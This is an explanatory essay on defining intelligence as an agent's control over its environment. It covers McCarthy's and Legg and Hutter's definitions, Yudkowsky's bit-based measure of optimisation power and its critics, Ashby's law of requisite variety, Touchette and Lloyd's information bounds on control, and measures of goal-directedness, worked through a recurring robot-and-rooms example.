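# Defining intelligence as an agent's capacity to control its environment

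## What does it mean to define intelligence as control?

Some definitions equate intelligence with the capacity to control an environment. Under these definitions, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can steer what happens around it toward outcomes it prefers. The idea comes mainly from artificial intelligence research. John McCarthy, who named the field, stated a version of it, as did the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Dictionaries and psychologists more often define intelligence by mental faculties such as memory, judgement and abstract reasoning, or by test scores.

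In this literature, an *agent* is any system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its *environment* is everything it acts on and observes, including other agents. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) proposed defining a *resource* as something an agent can use for several goals but that, once spent on one, is no longer available for the others.

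To illustrate these terms, suppose a robot stands in a hall with rooms numbered 1 to 8. It will enter one room and stay there, and it prefers higher numbers. It can enter rooms 1 and 2 without a key but needs the key for the others. A sensible policy is to enter the highest-numbered room it can. The key is a resource because the robot could use it on room 5 or room 8 but not both. A robot that cared only about getting into room 1 would lose nothing by using the key, so what counts as a resource depends on the goal.

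The robot's ranking of the rooms does not determine whether it would choose room 6 for certain or a coin toss between rooms 1 and 8, because a ranking does not record how much better one room is than another. A *utility function* records this by giving each outcome a number.

### From McCarthy to steering

McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Achieving a goal usually takes muscles, tools, money or other people's help as well as thought, and the word "computational" excludes everything but the thought. If the robot reaches room 8 because it has a key and its program picks the best door, only the program counts as part of its intelligence. McCarthy gave no procedure for separating the program's contribution from the key's.

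McCarthy also did not think the definition was finished. He answered "Not yet" to the question of whether anyone had a solid definition that did not depend on human intelligence, because researchers could not say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. He was more certain about what kinds of things could be intelligent. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), he related intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them.

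His formula has lasted. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), repeated it almost word for word in an interview with AIhub. A commenter on the forum post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* added that the goals need not be the agent's own, since an intelligent servant is conceivable. To judge how well the robot steers, we need to know that it ranks high numbers above low ones, but not whether that ranking is its own or its designer's.

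*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions, and most of those by AI researchers refer to goals. Ben Goertzel defines intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". James Albus describes it as acting in ways that raise the probability of success in an uncertain environment, and Ray Kurzweil as making the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter distilled the collection into their own definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also turned into a formula called universal intelligence. The wide range of environments is their addition to McCarthy's definition. A chess program that can only win at chess scores poorly on breadth, even though it achieves its goal very well.

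In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky went through the same collection and dismissed the entries from dictionaries and psychologists as black boxes with human parts inside. This criticism fits definitions of intelligence as the capacity to reason and understand, which explain it by other human faculties that need explaining just as much. But it doesn't fit every entry. Merriam-Webster's includes applying knowledge "to manipulate one's environment", and the psychologist Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life within your own social setting.

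A larger group of psychologists in the collection speaks of adapting to the environment. This can mean changing the environment, such as by lighting a fire in the cold, but it can also mean changing oneself to suit it, as an animal does when it grows a thicker coat. The Encyclopaedia Britannica's entry covers both, as well as moving to a different environment. Under a control definition, adapting counts only to the extent that it brings about something the agent prefers.

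The talk of steering comes from a series of posts that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. In one of them, *Optimization*, he wrote that if he thinks someone is a powerful intelligence and knows something of their preferences, he predicts that they will "steer reality into regions" that they prefer. On this account, a system steers when the outcome is easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A spectator can predict that Deep Blue will win far more easily than they can predict its next move or the final position of the pieces. The reverse is true of billiard balls after a shot, because nobody can normally predict where they will end up without following every collision.

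If we can assign preferences freely, we can describe anything as steering. We could say, for example, that the lottery wanted to draw the six numbers it drew on 28 October 2008. Yudkowsky gave the definition some protection against this by requiring that stating what a system wants and how capable it is should shorten our description of what happens or, better, help us predict it beforehand. A "preference" for six particular numbers takes as long to state as the numbers themselves and doesn't help predict the next draw.

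### Prediction and steering

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that AI smarter than humans would wipe out humanity. They divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. In an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they explain that they separate the two mainly because people can grade predictions without knowing what the predictor wants.

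Suppose a forecaster thinks the sky will be blue with probability 0.8 and reports some probability *p* of blue. If the score is the probability given to whatever turns out true, the forecaster's average score is 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which keeps rising until *p* reaches 1. This rule rewards overconfidence, since an honest report of 0.8 scores 0.68 on average and a false claim of certainty scores 0.8. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64 for the honest report, leaving out the 0.04 contributed by cases where the sky is not blue.) If the score is instead the *logarithm* of that probability, the average becomes 0.8 log *p* + 0.2 log(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.8. Other rules reward honesty too, but only the logarithm also gives the same total whether one asks about the sky's colour and the ground's wetness together or separately. Two minds that start from the same information and keep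 improving by this standard will tend toward the same predictions.

Agents that steer well, by contrast, need not converge on the same outcome. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and aim at opposite results. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes, then a pineapple pizza on the table is evidence that Alice steered badly or that Bob steered well. Agents with different goals can share much of the same *skill*, just as driving lessons are useful wherever the pupil wants to go, but that skill doesn't determine their goals.

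Yudkowsky and Soares use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to support their claim that prediction and steering are separable. They state it roughly, as saying that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function. (Strictly, the theorem takes the probabilities as given and derives only the utility function; Leonard Savage derived both in 1954.) Their example of the waste is Aesop's fox, who spends energy leaping for some grapes, fails, and decides they must be sour, letting his failure at steering change his prediction. If he later refuses to pay a rabbit a pittance to fetch them, he has either wasted the leap or missed out on the grapes.

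The authors concede that real minds do not have separate modules for prediction and steering. Predicting the physical world well requires steering, because someone has to design experiments and notice halfway through that the magnets are too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* raises a different doubt, about whether steering toward a chosen outcome describes people well. If he is right, the definition fits people only part of the time. That is awkward for an account that takes humans as its leading example of intelligence, though less so if the account allows degrees.

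### What the definition is for

Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster in its wheel have almost nothing in common internally, but they are all engines because each turns some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, the stock market does a narrow kind of predicting and the chess program Stockfish does a narrow kind of steering, though their internals resemble neither each other nor a brain. A definition of intelligence based on results can cover all three.

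Defining intelligence as control also avoids using people as the standard. In the Turing test, a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell it from a person. Yudkowsky compared this to saying that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, which is true but doesn't help someone building an aeroplane. He thought IQ tests were no better, and imagined the Wright brothers working with a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon. McCarthy gave the example of repeating back a long string of digits, which is a good test item for children because it correlates with many other intellectual abilities, but is trivial for even a very limited computer.

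The third attraction is that the definition concerns effects. Yudkowsky wrote in *Optimization* that if an AI wiped out humanity, people would be just as dead even if a philosopher had shown that it was "not really intelligent". An AI with only a weak ability to steer could do neither much good nor much harm. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another supplement to their book, he and Soares say they use the word for capabilities rather than the processes behind them. They don't mind if other people use it differently.

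That concession makes the definition a choice of vocabulary, so nobody can refute it by pointing out that ordinary speakers mean something else by "intelligent". One can still ask whether the definition picks out a single thing.

### Exercised control, available control and ability

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the book conflates understanding with acting, and so makes every sufficiently intelligent system a shaper of the world by definition. Yet an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict commuting times but cannot clear the traffic. The objection is sound in one respect, since a definition cannot settle whether a particular predictor will pursue goals. But in both examples the ability could contribute to control, even though it is not control itself. The economist's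 understanding would help her if she began to trade, and a driver who follows Google Maps gets home sooner.

"Control" can mean two things. *Exercised control* is how far an agent actually moved the outcome toward what it prefers, and *available control* is the range of outcomes it could bring about if it chose to. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv made this distinction in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), where they proposed a measure of what an agent could do in principle, as opposed to the change it actually makes. They pointed out that an agent with a hundred different actions has no control if all of them lead to the same perceived result. An agent that can reliably force the world into either of two states it can tell apart has two futures to choose from, even if it never acts. Mental ability, the part McCarthy called computational, helps to produce both kinds of control.

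Suppose three robots are in the hall, and each prefers higher numbers. Robots A and B run the same program, which compares the doors that will open and takes the best one. Robot C's program takes the nearest door, which happens to lead to room 1.

| Robot | Key | Program | Rooms it could enter | Room it enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | best door | 2 | 2 |
| B | yes | best door | 8 | 8 |
| C | yes | nearest door | 8 | 1 |

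B ranks first by exercised control, followed by A and then C. B and C tie for first by available control, with A behind them. A and B tie for first by the quality of the program, and C comes last. Defining intelligence as control does not by itself specify which of these rankings is the ranking by intelligence.

Even the table's entries are debatable. It lists eight rooms for robot C because C's body and key would take it through any door, but C's program will never send it to room 8, and one could fairly say that C "can" enter only room 1. If the builders had put room 8 nearest to the hall, C would have matched B exactly without comparing anything, so a single result is weak evidence of ability. Yudkowsky required an optimisation process to reach the same goal on different occasions and from different starting points, and robot C would fail that condition if someone rearranged the doors.

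Readers of Yudkowsky's *Optimization* noticed the gap between power and ability. One commenter objected that if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, then amputating a man's limbs immediately makes him less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man loses *optimisation power*, his name for the ability to shape the world, while intelligence is the efficient use of time, computation and bodily means to that end. On this view, someone who can shape the world as he wishes without limbs must be very intelligent. Another reader imagined two identical computers sealed underground on the Moon, only one of which has enough energy within reach to get out. He asked whether the energy should count as part of the system and, if so, how much of the universe should be included with it. Commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky's later post on how to count steering in bits,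 the economist Robin Hanson similarly objected that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals.

Anyone who uses the definition therefore has to answer several questions. How much control did the agent have, and compared with what? Which outcomes was it steering toward, and can we measure its control without knowing them? How much of the result is due to the agent, and how much to its key, money or helpers? What happens to its control when another agent wants the same room? If the same program gets to the door first because it runs on a faster machine, has the program become more intelligent?

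## How can steering be measured in bits?

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring steering by the size of the target the agent hits. This requires the agent's preference ordering and a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes. If there are finitely many outcomes, we can count them. We count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent reached, including that one, and divide by the total number of outcomes. The result is the chance of doing at least as well by picking an outcome at random.

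These chances soon become too small to handle. It would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. So Yudkowsky took the base-two logarithm and reversed its sign, which gives smaller targets larger scores. He called the score *optimisation power*:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

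The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means a target half the size. A robot that reaches the best of eight rooms has hit one outcome in 8, or 3 bits, because 8 is 2³. If it does the same in a second hall, it has hit one pair of rooms in 64, or 6 bits. These are the scores for the hall with eight rooms, where the robot prefers higher numbers:

| Room entered | Rooms at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
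| 8 | 1 of 8 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 2 of 8 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 3 of 8 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 4 of 8 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5 of 8 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 6 of 8 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 7 of 8 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 8 of 8 | 0.00 |

Robot B scores 3 bits for reaching room 8. Robot A, which has no key, scores 0.19 bits for reaching room 2, and robot C scores 0 bits for taking the nearest door, which leads to room 1. The calculation uses only each robot's ranking of the rooms, so a robot that preferred low numbers would score 3 bits for reaching room 1. This lets us compare agents with opposite goals on one scale.

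### Choosing the baseline

Robot A's 0.19 bits seems low, since A made the best choice it could. If we count only the two rooms that open without a key, A reached the better of the two and scores 1 bit. The scores differ because they use different *baselines*, or assumptions about what would happen without the agent's steering. The lower score is relative to a robot that has the key and chooses at random, while the higher score is relative to one that chooses at random without the key.

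Even under the second baseline, A and B get different scores, although they run the same program and neither could have done better. When outcomes are equally likely, an agent that always gets the best one scores the logarithm of the number of outcomes in the baseline, which is 1 bit for two rooms and 3 bits for eight. If the baseline contains just the rooms the agent can reach, a perfect agent's score therefore depends only on how much control is available to it.

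It's also easy to inflate the score by adding outcomes the robot can't reach. Suppose the builders add eight more rooms and brick up their doors, and the robot ranks all of these rooms below the original eight. Room 8 is now the best of sixteen and earns 4 bits instead of 3. The other original rooms each gain one bit too, including room 1, even though the robot behaves exactly as before.

The 2023 forum post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a default probability distribution. The score becomes minus the logarithm of the default probability of doing at least as well as the agent did. Bricked-up rooms have probability zero and drop out. But someone still has to choose the default, which in the post can be either what happens if the agent doesn't act or what happens if it takes some standard action. If the default is not acting, the robot never leaves the hall, so its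 chance of reaching any room is zero. Minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, so even robot C would get an infinite score. If the default is picking a door at random, the scores match the table above.

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought finding the right default was basically the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a good default would reflect that. But we would need to know what makes some tasks harder than others to construct such a default, and that is close to what we wanted to measure.

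Another commenter worried that the score depends on the observer's knowledge. Someone who understands how an agent works will expect it to succeed, so it might not count as an optimiser for them. The reply was that the baseline describes what we would expect *if there were no optimiser*, whatever we actually believe. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, has pointed out that this supposition is awkward. In an example of Yudkowsky's, a friend drives him to the airport through streets he doesn't know. If Yudkowsky samples routes from his real beliefs, the car reaches the airport every time, because he believes the friend is trying to get there. To get a baseline of random turns, he has to forget the friend's purpose while keeping everything else he knows. Demski suspects that a general recipe for this would need some way of detecting agents. If so, the measure can only test things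 we already suspect are agents.

### Luck and the size of the gain

A robot that chooses blindly among all eight rooms scores about 1.09 bits on average, the mean of the last column in the table. As the number of rooms grows, this average approaches 1.44 bits. So a score of a bit or two from one trial is very little evidence of steering. High scores are stronger evidence, because the chance of getting *n* bits or more by luck is at most 1 in 2ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for 10 bits.

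Yudkowsky linked this directly to evidence, since a highly optimised result would be very surprising without an optimiser. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a mistake people make with p-values. If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would rarely happen by chance. We have to compare how likely the result is with an optimiser and without one.

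To reduce the role of luck, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by the average number of bits over its possible outcomes. But this measure ignores how much better one outcome is than another, so a worse choice can score higher. In the earlier choice between room 6 for certain and a coin toss between rooms 1 and 8, room 6 scores 1.42 bits and the coin toss averages 1.5. Yet if each room is worth its number to the robot, the coin toss is worth only 4.5 on average, compared with 6 for the certain room.

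*How to measure optimisation power*, a forum post from 2012, raises a similar complaint. It argues that an AI is "not one to fear" if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better. Commenters attributed this to the problem being solved rather than to the measure. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the maximum, one bit of optimisation is enough to reach that level, and the next hundred bits can add almost nothing. This fairly defends bits as a measure of selectiveness. But defining intelligence as control was appealing partly because it dealt with effects, and to know how much good or harm an agent will do, we also need to know how much is at stake.

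### Small targets and hard problems

The philosopher Toby Ord asked Yudkowsky to consider two tasks. In the first, a program has to output ten million identical bits. Only two of the 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the program has to output ten million bits that sound like a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code can solve the first task, while composing the song seems to take much more intelligence.

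Yudkowsky replied that the first task, producing identical bits, looks easy because we immediately think of a short program that prints the same bit over and over, and we don't notice the mental work of inventing it. Someone who could only submit random strings to a black box and get back "yes" or "no" would find the identical bits harder to hit than the song. He concluded that impressiveness to humans is a different quantity from optimisation, and that one should define it using optimisation, the more basic notion. Deep Blue illustrates the difference. Its programmers did their work once, so a human onlooker won't find all its wins together more impressive than the feat of writing the program, but the machine has to optimise each game afresh.

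Another commenter pointed out that if the black box reports how close each attempt came, instead of only yes or no, the same bits again become far easier to find than the song. The difficulty of a search therefore depends on the feedback as well as the size of the target. Yudkowsky accepted something like this when a reader compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest of many peaks, two tasks that could have the same chance of success at random. He answered that the comparison was about effort, which depends on who is searching, since natural selection may get stuck where a human engineer would succeed immediately.

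Some differences in difficulty are harder to attribute to the searcher. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compared subtraction with satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true. If we choose a subtraction problem and a 100-variable formula that each have exactly one right answer among 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, solving either is worth 100 bits. A pocket calculator can do the subtraction, but no known method solves every satisfiability problem quickly. An efficient general method would be an enormous advance, yet solving the formula with it would score the same 100 bits as the calculator's subtraction.

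So we can't use the measure to tell how sophisticated an algorithm is. But slowness can lower the score if we measure a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than an abstract algorithm. An AI that tries every possibility in turn scores poorly if it is smashed after a year, before it has found anything. Yudkowsky accounts for resources separately, by defining intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used.

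### Attempts at repair

An obvious way to make the measure account for stakes is to use a utility function, but utilities have no natural zero or unit. If we add 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiply them all by 5, they still describe the same preferences, so a measure of optimisation shouldn't change.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries subtracting the worst outcome's utility from every outcome's utility. It then calculates what share of the resulting default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose each room's utility is its number. Room 1 then contributes 0, room 2 contributes 1, and so on up to 7 for room 8, for a total of 28. Room 8 supplies 7 of the 28, or a quarter, so reaching it scores 2 bits.

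Suppose we add a furnace with a utility of −1,000, which the robot has no chance of entering. Room 8 is now 1,008 above the new minimum and the total is 8,036, so its score rises to just under 3 bits. This is a flaw in the measure, since an outcome that can't happen changes the result. The furnace pushes the score back toward the one we get from the ranking alone, because the differences between the rooms become tiny next to their distance from the furnace. The post wrongly claims that an invented worst outcome can push the score as low as we like.

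The formula also fails in the case that motivated it. According to the post, reaching the second-best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best. But the worst outcome adds nothing to the total, so the top two always make up all of it, and the second-best scores zero bits however good it is.

John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents, found a different link between utilities and bits. An ideal code gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes, using log₂(1/*q*) bits for an outcome of probability *q*. Wentworth turned utilities into probabilities. One way to do this is to make each outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. An outcome's description length is then a constant minus its utility, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected description length. In the hall, room 8 takes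 about 0.99 bits to describe and room 1 about 7.99, a difference of 7 bits, which equals their difference in utility.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that this doesn't measure optimisation, because the bits are just relabelled utilities. If we double every utility, the gap between rooms 8 and 1 grows to 14 bits, even though the robot's preferences are the same.

The same writers returned to the problem in August 2023 with a list of formal requirements:

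- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should make only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number should make no difference.
- Adding a constant to all utilities should make no difference either.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level should score zero.
- An action with higher expected utility should always score more than one with lower expected utility.
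- If we choose between two actions by lottery, the score should be the weighted average of their scores.

They proved that a measure meets all six requirements only if it is expected utility, with the zero set at the default and some choice of unit. For the eight rooms, one such measure subtracts 4.5 from the expected room number and divides by 7. Room 8 scores 0.5, room 6 scores about 0.21 and blind choice scores 0. These scores are sensible, but they add no information beyond the utilities. They had hoped to find a new and useful quantity, like the one Claude Shannon's theory of information added to probability theory. They regarded the proof as fairly strong evidence against finding one that met their requirements. It isn't conclusive, since the unit may depend on the default and the preferences in interesting ways.

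Yudkowsky's measure breaks three of the six requirements. Blind choice scores 1.09 bits instead of zero, the coin toss scores higher than reaching room 6 for certain, and a tiny change in utility can change the score abruptly by making two outcomes tie. Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that breaks only the requirement about lotteries. It measures the smallest change to the default distribution that would produce an equally good expected result, so an agent gets no credit for wasted motion. With the distance measure used, however, reaching room 8 for certain is infinitely far from an even spread over the rooms.

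Alex Altair, who has also worked on measuring optimisation, thinks it is a mistake to look for a utility-based measure of it. On his view, optimisation is just movement up an ordering, and natural selection does it without weighing anything. Utilities become necessary when an *agent* has to choose between gambles. If he is right, the coin toss shows only that Yudkowsky's measure is an incomplete measure of good decisions. That still matters if we want to use it to define intelligence.

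Some more recent work takes an optimiser's power as an input instead of measuring it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as a rule that takes a starting distribution, a target and a number *k* for its power, and returns a new distribution. At *k* = 0 the distribution stays the same. As *k* grows, the target's expected value never falls, and in the limit the probability concentrates on the best outcomes. One of the paper's examples multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(*k* × value) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With eight equally likely rooms and *k* = 1, room 8 ends up with a probability of about 63%. But the definition also allows an optimiser that puts all the probability on the best outcome at any *k* above zero, so we can use *k* to order the settings of one optimiser but not to compare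 two different ones.

### Systems that keep steering

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) calls something an optimising system if it tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. This definition doesn't score single outcomes. If someone turns robot B around or pushes it back into the hall, it still ends up in room 8. A robot that rolled into room 8 because the floor happened to slope that way would match B's 3 bits, but a hard push might send it elsewhere.

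Robustness is central to this definition, whereas Yudkowsky had used it as a safeguard against luck. The definition also treats the agent and its surroundings as a single system, so we don't need to imagine the world without the agent. However, it doesn't give a single number, because a system may resist one kind of disturbance and not another. It is also broad enough to include a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on the slopes, though few people would call the ball an agent.

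Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. In *selection*, a process can evaluate many candidates and keep the best, as when a computer searches through designs for a wing. In *control*, a system such as a thermostat or a guided missile acts on the actual world and can't undo its choices. Bits work well for measuring selection because the candidates provide a baseline. The best of a thousand random designs will typically score ten or eleven bits. In control, the alternatives never happen, so we have to work out what they would have been. Selection and control often occur together. Robot B's program performs selection when it compares doors before the robot moves, but the walk through the hall is control, because the robot gets only one.

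### What observation adds

A controller that can't undo its choices depends on knowing its situation. Suppose the eight doors stand in a ring, and every night a motor turns the rooms behind them by a random number of places, so that each door leads to room 8 one day in eight. If robot B knows nothing about the motor, it averages 1.09 bits whichever door it chooses. If it can read the motor's position, it can reach room 8 every day.

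The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby derived a general limit for such cases in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagined a table in which a disturbance determines the row, a regulator then chooses the column, and the cell gives the outcome. No outcome appears twice in the same column, so the regulator has to use different columns to get the same outcome in different rows. With nine rows and three columns, it can keep the outcome the same for at most three rows, so at least three different outcomes must occur. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of moves. When variety is measured as a logarithm, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of the regulator's moves.

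Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*. It concerns which arrangements of a table are possible, so no new material or machine could overturn it. Some environments absorb part of the disturbance themselves, which makes the regulator's job easier. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page, accounts for this buffering by subtracting another term.

The regulator also has to learn which disturbance has occurred. Ashby concluded that its capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits per second. Since ships normally manage with this, the gusts, traffic and shoals they face must normally bring no more than 6.3 bits of disturbance per second.

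Ashby pointed out that if a regulator can hold an outcome constant at any chosen value despite every disturbance, then whoever sets the value has complete control over the outcome. In the ring of doors, a robot that can reliably reach room 8 could use the same reading to reliably reach room 3.

The physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd put a price on what the controller learns. They measured disorder by *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to specify a system's state. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared controllers that act blindly with controllers that first observe the system. Their bound is:

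entropy removed ≤ most entropy a blind controller could remove + information observed

The *information observed* is the mutual information between the system's starting state and the controller's action. It is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces our uncertainty about the starting state.

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If the states are equally likely, the system has one bit of entropy, and a controller that can't see the state can't remove any of it. A controller that sees the state can flip every 1 and leave every 0, which removes the whole bit. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), they added a sensor that is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong one time in ten, the controller gains about 0.53 bits of information and removes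 about the same amount of entropy.

The proof sorts the occasions by the action taken. Within each group, the controller always takes the same action, as a blind controller might, so it can remove no more entropy from that group than the best blind controller could. Its only further advantage comes from the sorting, and the mutual information measures how much uncertainty the sorting removes.

In the ring of doors, a blind choice removes no entropy, so each bit must come from observation:

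| Bits read from the motor | Rooms the robot can end up in | Entropy left | Average optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 8 | 3 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 1 | 5 to 8 | 2 bits | 1.85 bits |
| 2 | 7 or 8 | 1 bit | 2.50 bits |
| 3 | 8 | 0 bits | 3.00 bits |

Each bit observed removes one bit of entropy but adds less than one bit of optimisation power. The two quantities differ because entropy doesn't depend on the robot's goal. A robot that always ended up in room 1 would leave no entropy, but its optimisation power would be zero.

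Yudkowsky described his own measure as a kind of entropy relative to a preference ordering. He imagined a switch in an unknown position that decides whether the world is saved. Forcing the switch into the right position moves one bit of ordinary entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. Nobody has a preference about the photon, so the world has become more ordered relative to people's preferences.

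Because Touchette and Lloyd's bound ignores preferences, it can fail to show that an agent has observed anything. If the hall also has a chute that always drops the robot into room 1, a blind robot can remove all 3 bits of entropy by jumping in. A robot that reaches room 8 every day must still have looked at the motor, but the bound no longer implies this. Replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't help if we keep the same kind of blind maximum. A blind controller with the luckiest starting state and the right action makes the largest possible gain, so a controller that observes could never exceed it.

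The bound also covers only one step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version very weak because it guarantees only that *some* strategy obeys the limit. That version leaves out the connections between earlier measurements and the current action, and other strategies may violate it. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) considers agents that maximise reward over many steps. If an environment has *n* states and *m* actions, and every possible set of rules for it is equally likely, an optimal policy contains *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about those rules. With eight states and four actions, that is 16 bits. The figure is the same for every non-constant reward function, so it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the goal.

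### How one bit can unlock many

Wentworth conjectured that each bit an agent observes can add at most one bit of optimisation, but then found a counterexample. In it, a vault has a million switches that respond only to someone who enters a 50-bit code. Someone who knows the code can set the switches however they like, which is a million bits of optimisation, while someone who guesses has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of getting in and so averages about a billionth of a bit. Knowing the code therefore adds almost a million bits of optimisation, when the conjecture would allow at most 50.

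A single bit can do the same. If the code is one bit long, a guess works half the time and is worth about half a million bits, so learning the code adds another half a million. Learning the code would add more if there were more switches, so dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, gives the answer as "arbitrarily many".

This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's bound, although their first paper describes each observed bit as removing at most one *additional* bit of entropy. As their second paper makes explicit, the bound compares the observing controller with a blind controller given the most favourable starting distribution, which need not be the one the observing controller faces. For the vault, the most favourable distribution has randomly set switches and a code that is certain to be, say, all zeros. A blind controller that always enters zeros can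 then turn every switch off and remove a million bits of entropy. The bound for a controller that reads the 50-bit code is therefore 1,000,050 bits, which the vault doesn't exceed. But a blind controller facing the *same* unknown code would remove almost nothing, and the bound doesn't limit the advantage over that controller to one bit per observed bit.

Touchette and Lloyd measured how far a controller narrows down the outcome, while Wentworth's measure reflects the range of outcomes an agent can produce on demand, or its available control. He supposed that the agent receives a random goal, and calculated how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. The difference hardly matters in the vault, because whoever has the code can do both. By either measure, 50 bits are enough only because somebody built the vault so that a short code would operate a million switches.

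## Can control be measured without knowing what the agent wants?

To count an agent's bits of optimisation, we need to know which outcomes it prefers. If we assume the wrong preferences, a very capable agent can seem incapable. For example, an AI that fills warehouses with paperclips but never makes a staple would seem incapable if we assumed it wanted staples.

Any test that scores all agents by one fixed goal can underrate agents that pursue other goals. This applies even to a goal as flexible as reward, because an agent that skilfully pursues something else may collect very little reward. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence scores agents by reward. According to AIhub, Sutton and three co-authors have suggested that maximising total reward may be enough to understand intelligence.

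Instead of assuming a goal, we could infer one from the agent's behaviour, measure the agent's options without referring to goals, or average how well the agent could do across many possible goals.

### Inferring the goal from behaviour

McCarthy defined intelligence in terms of achieving goals, so applying his definition requires a way to tell whether a system has any. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 essay in which Sutton borrowed an answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett held that whether a system has a goal depends partly on the *stance* an observer takes toward it. A resident can best understand a house's thermostat as trying to maintain a temperature, while a technician repairing it should think about the mechanism. For Sutton, a goal-seeking system is one that we can understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

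Observers who take this stance can still test it against evidence. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways a policy might have arisen. One is to draw rewards at random and find the best policy for them, and the other is to draw the policy itself at random. They rate a policy as more goal-directed the more likely it is under the first process relative to the second.

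Suppose robot B, which has the key and takes the best door, visits two halls and enters room 8 in both. The halls have the same eight numbered rooms, but the doors are in a different order. A robot that picks rooms at random has a 1/64 chance of entering room 8 both times. A robot that always takes the best room according to randomly drawn rewards will enter the same room in both halls, and there is a 1/8 chance that this will be room 8. The result is therefore eight times as likely if the robot has a goal. If we began by thinking the two explanations equally likely, we should now give the robot an 8/9 chance of having a goal. A visit to only one hall would not help us choose between the explanations, because any room could be the robot's favourite.

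Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to distinguish random policies from ones that were optimal for some reward, using ten thousand small random environments with ten states and four actions each. The most useful clue was whether the policy kept the agent in the same state. Policies that the classifiers rated as more goal-directed did this less often and tended to visit states with more exits.

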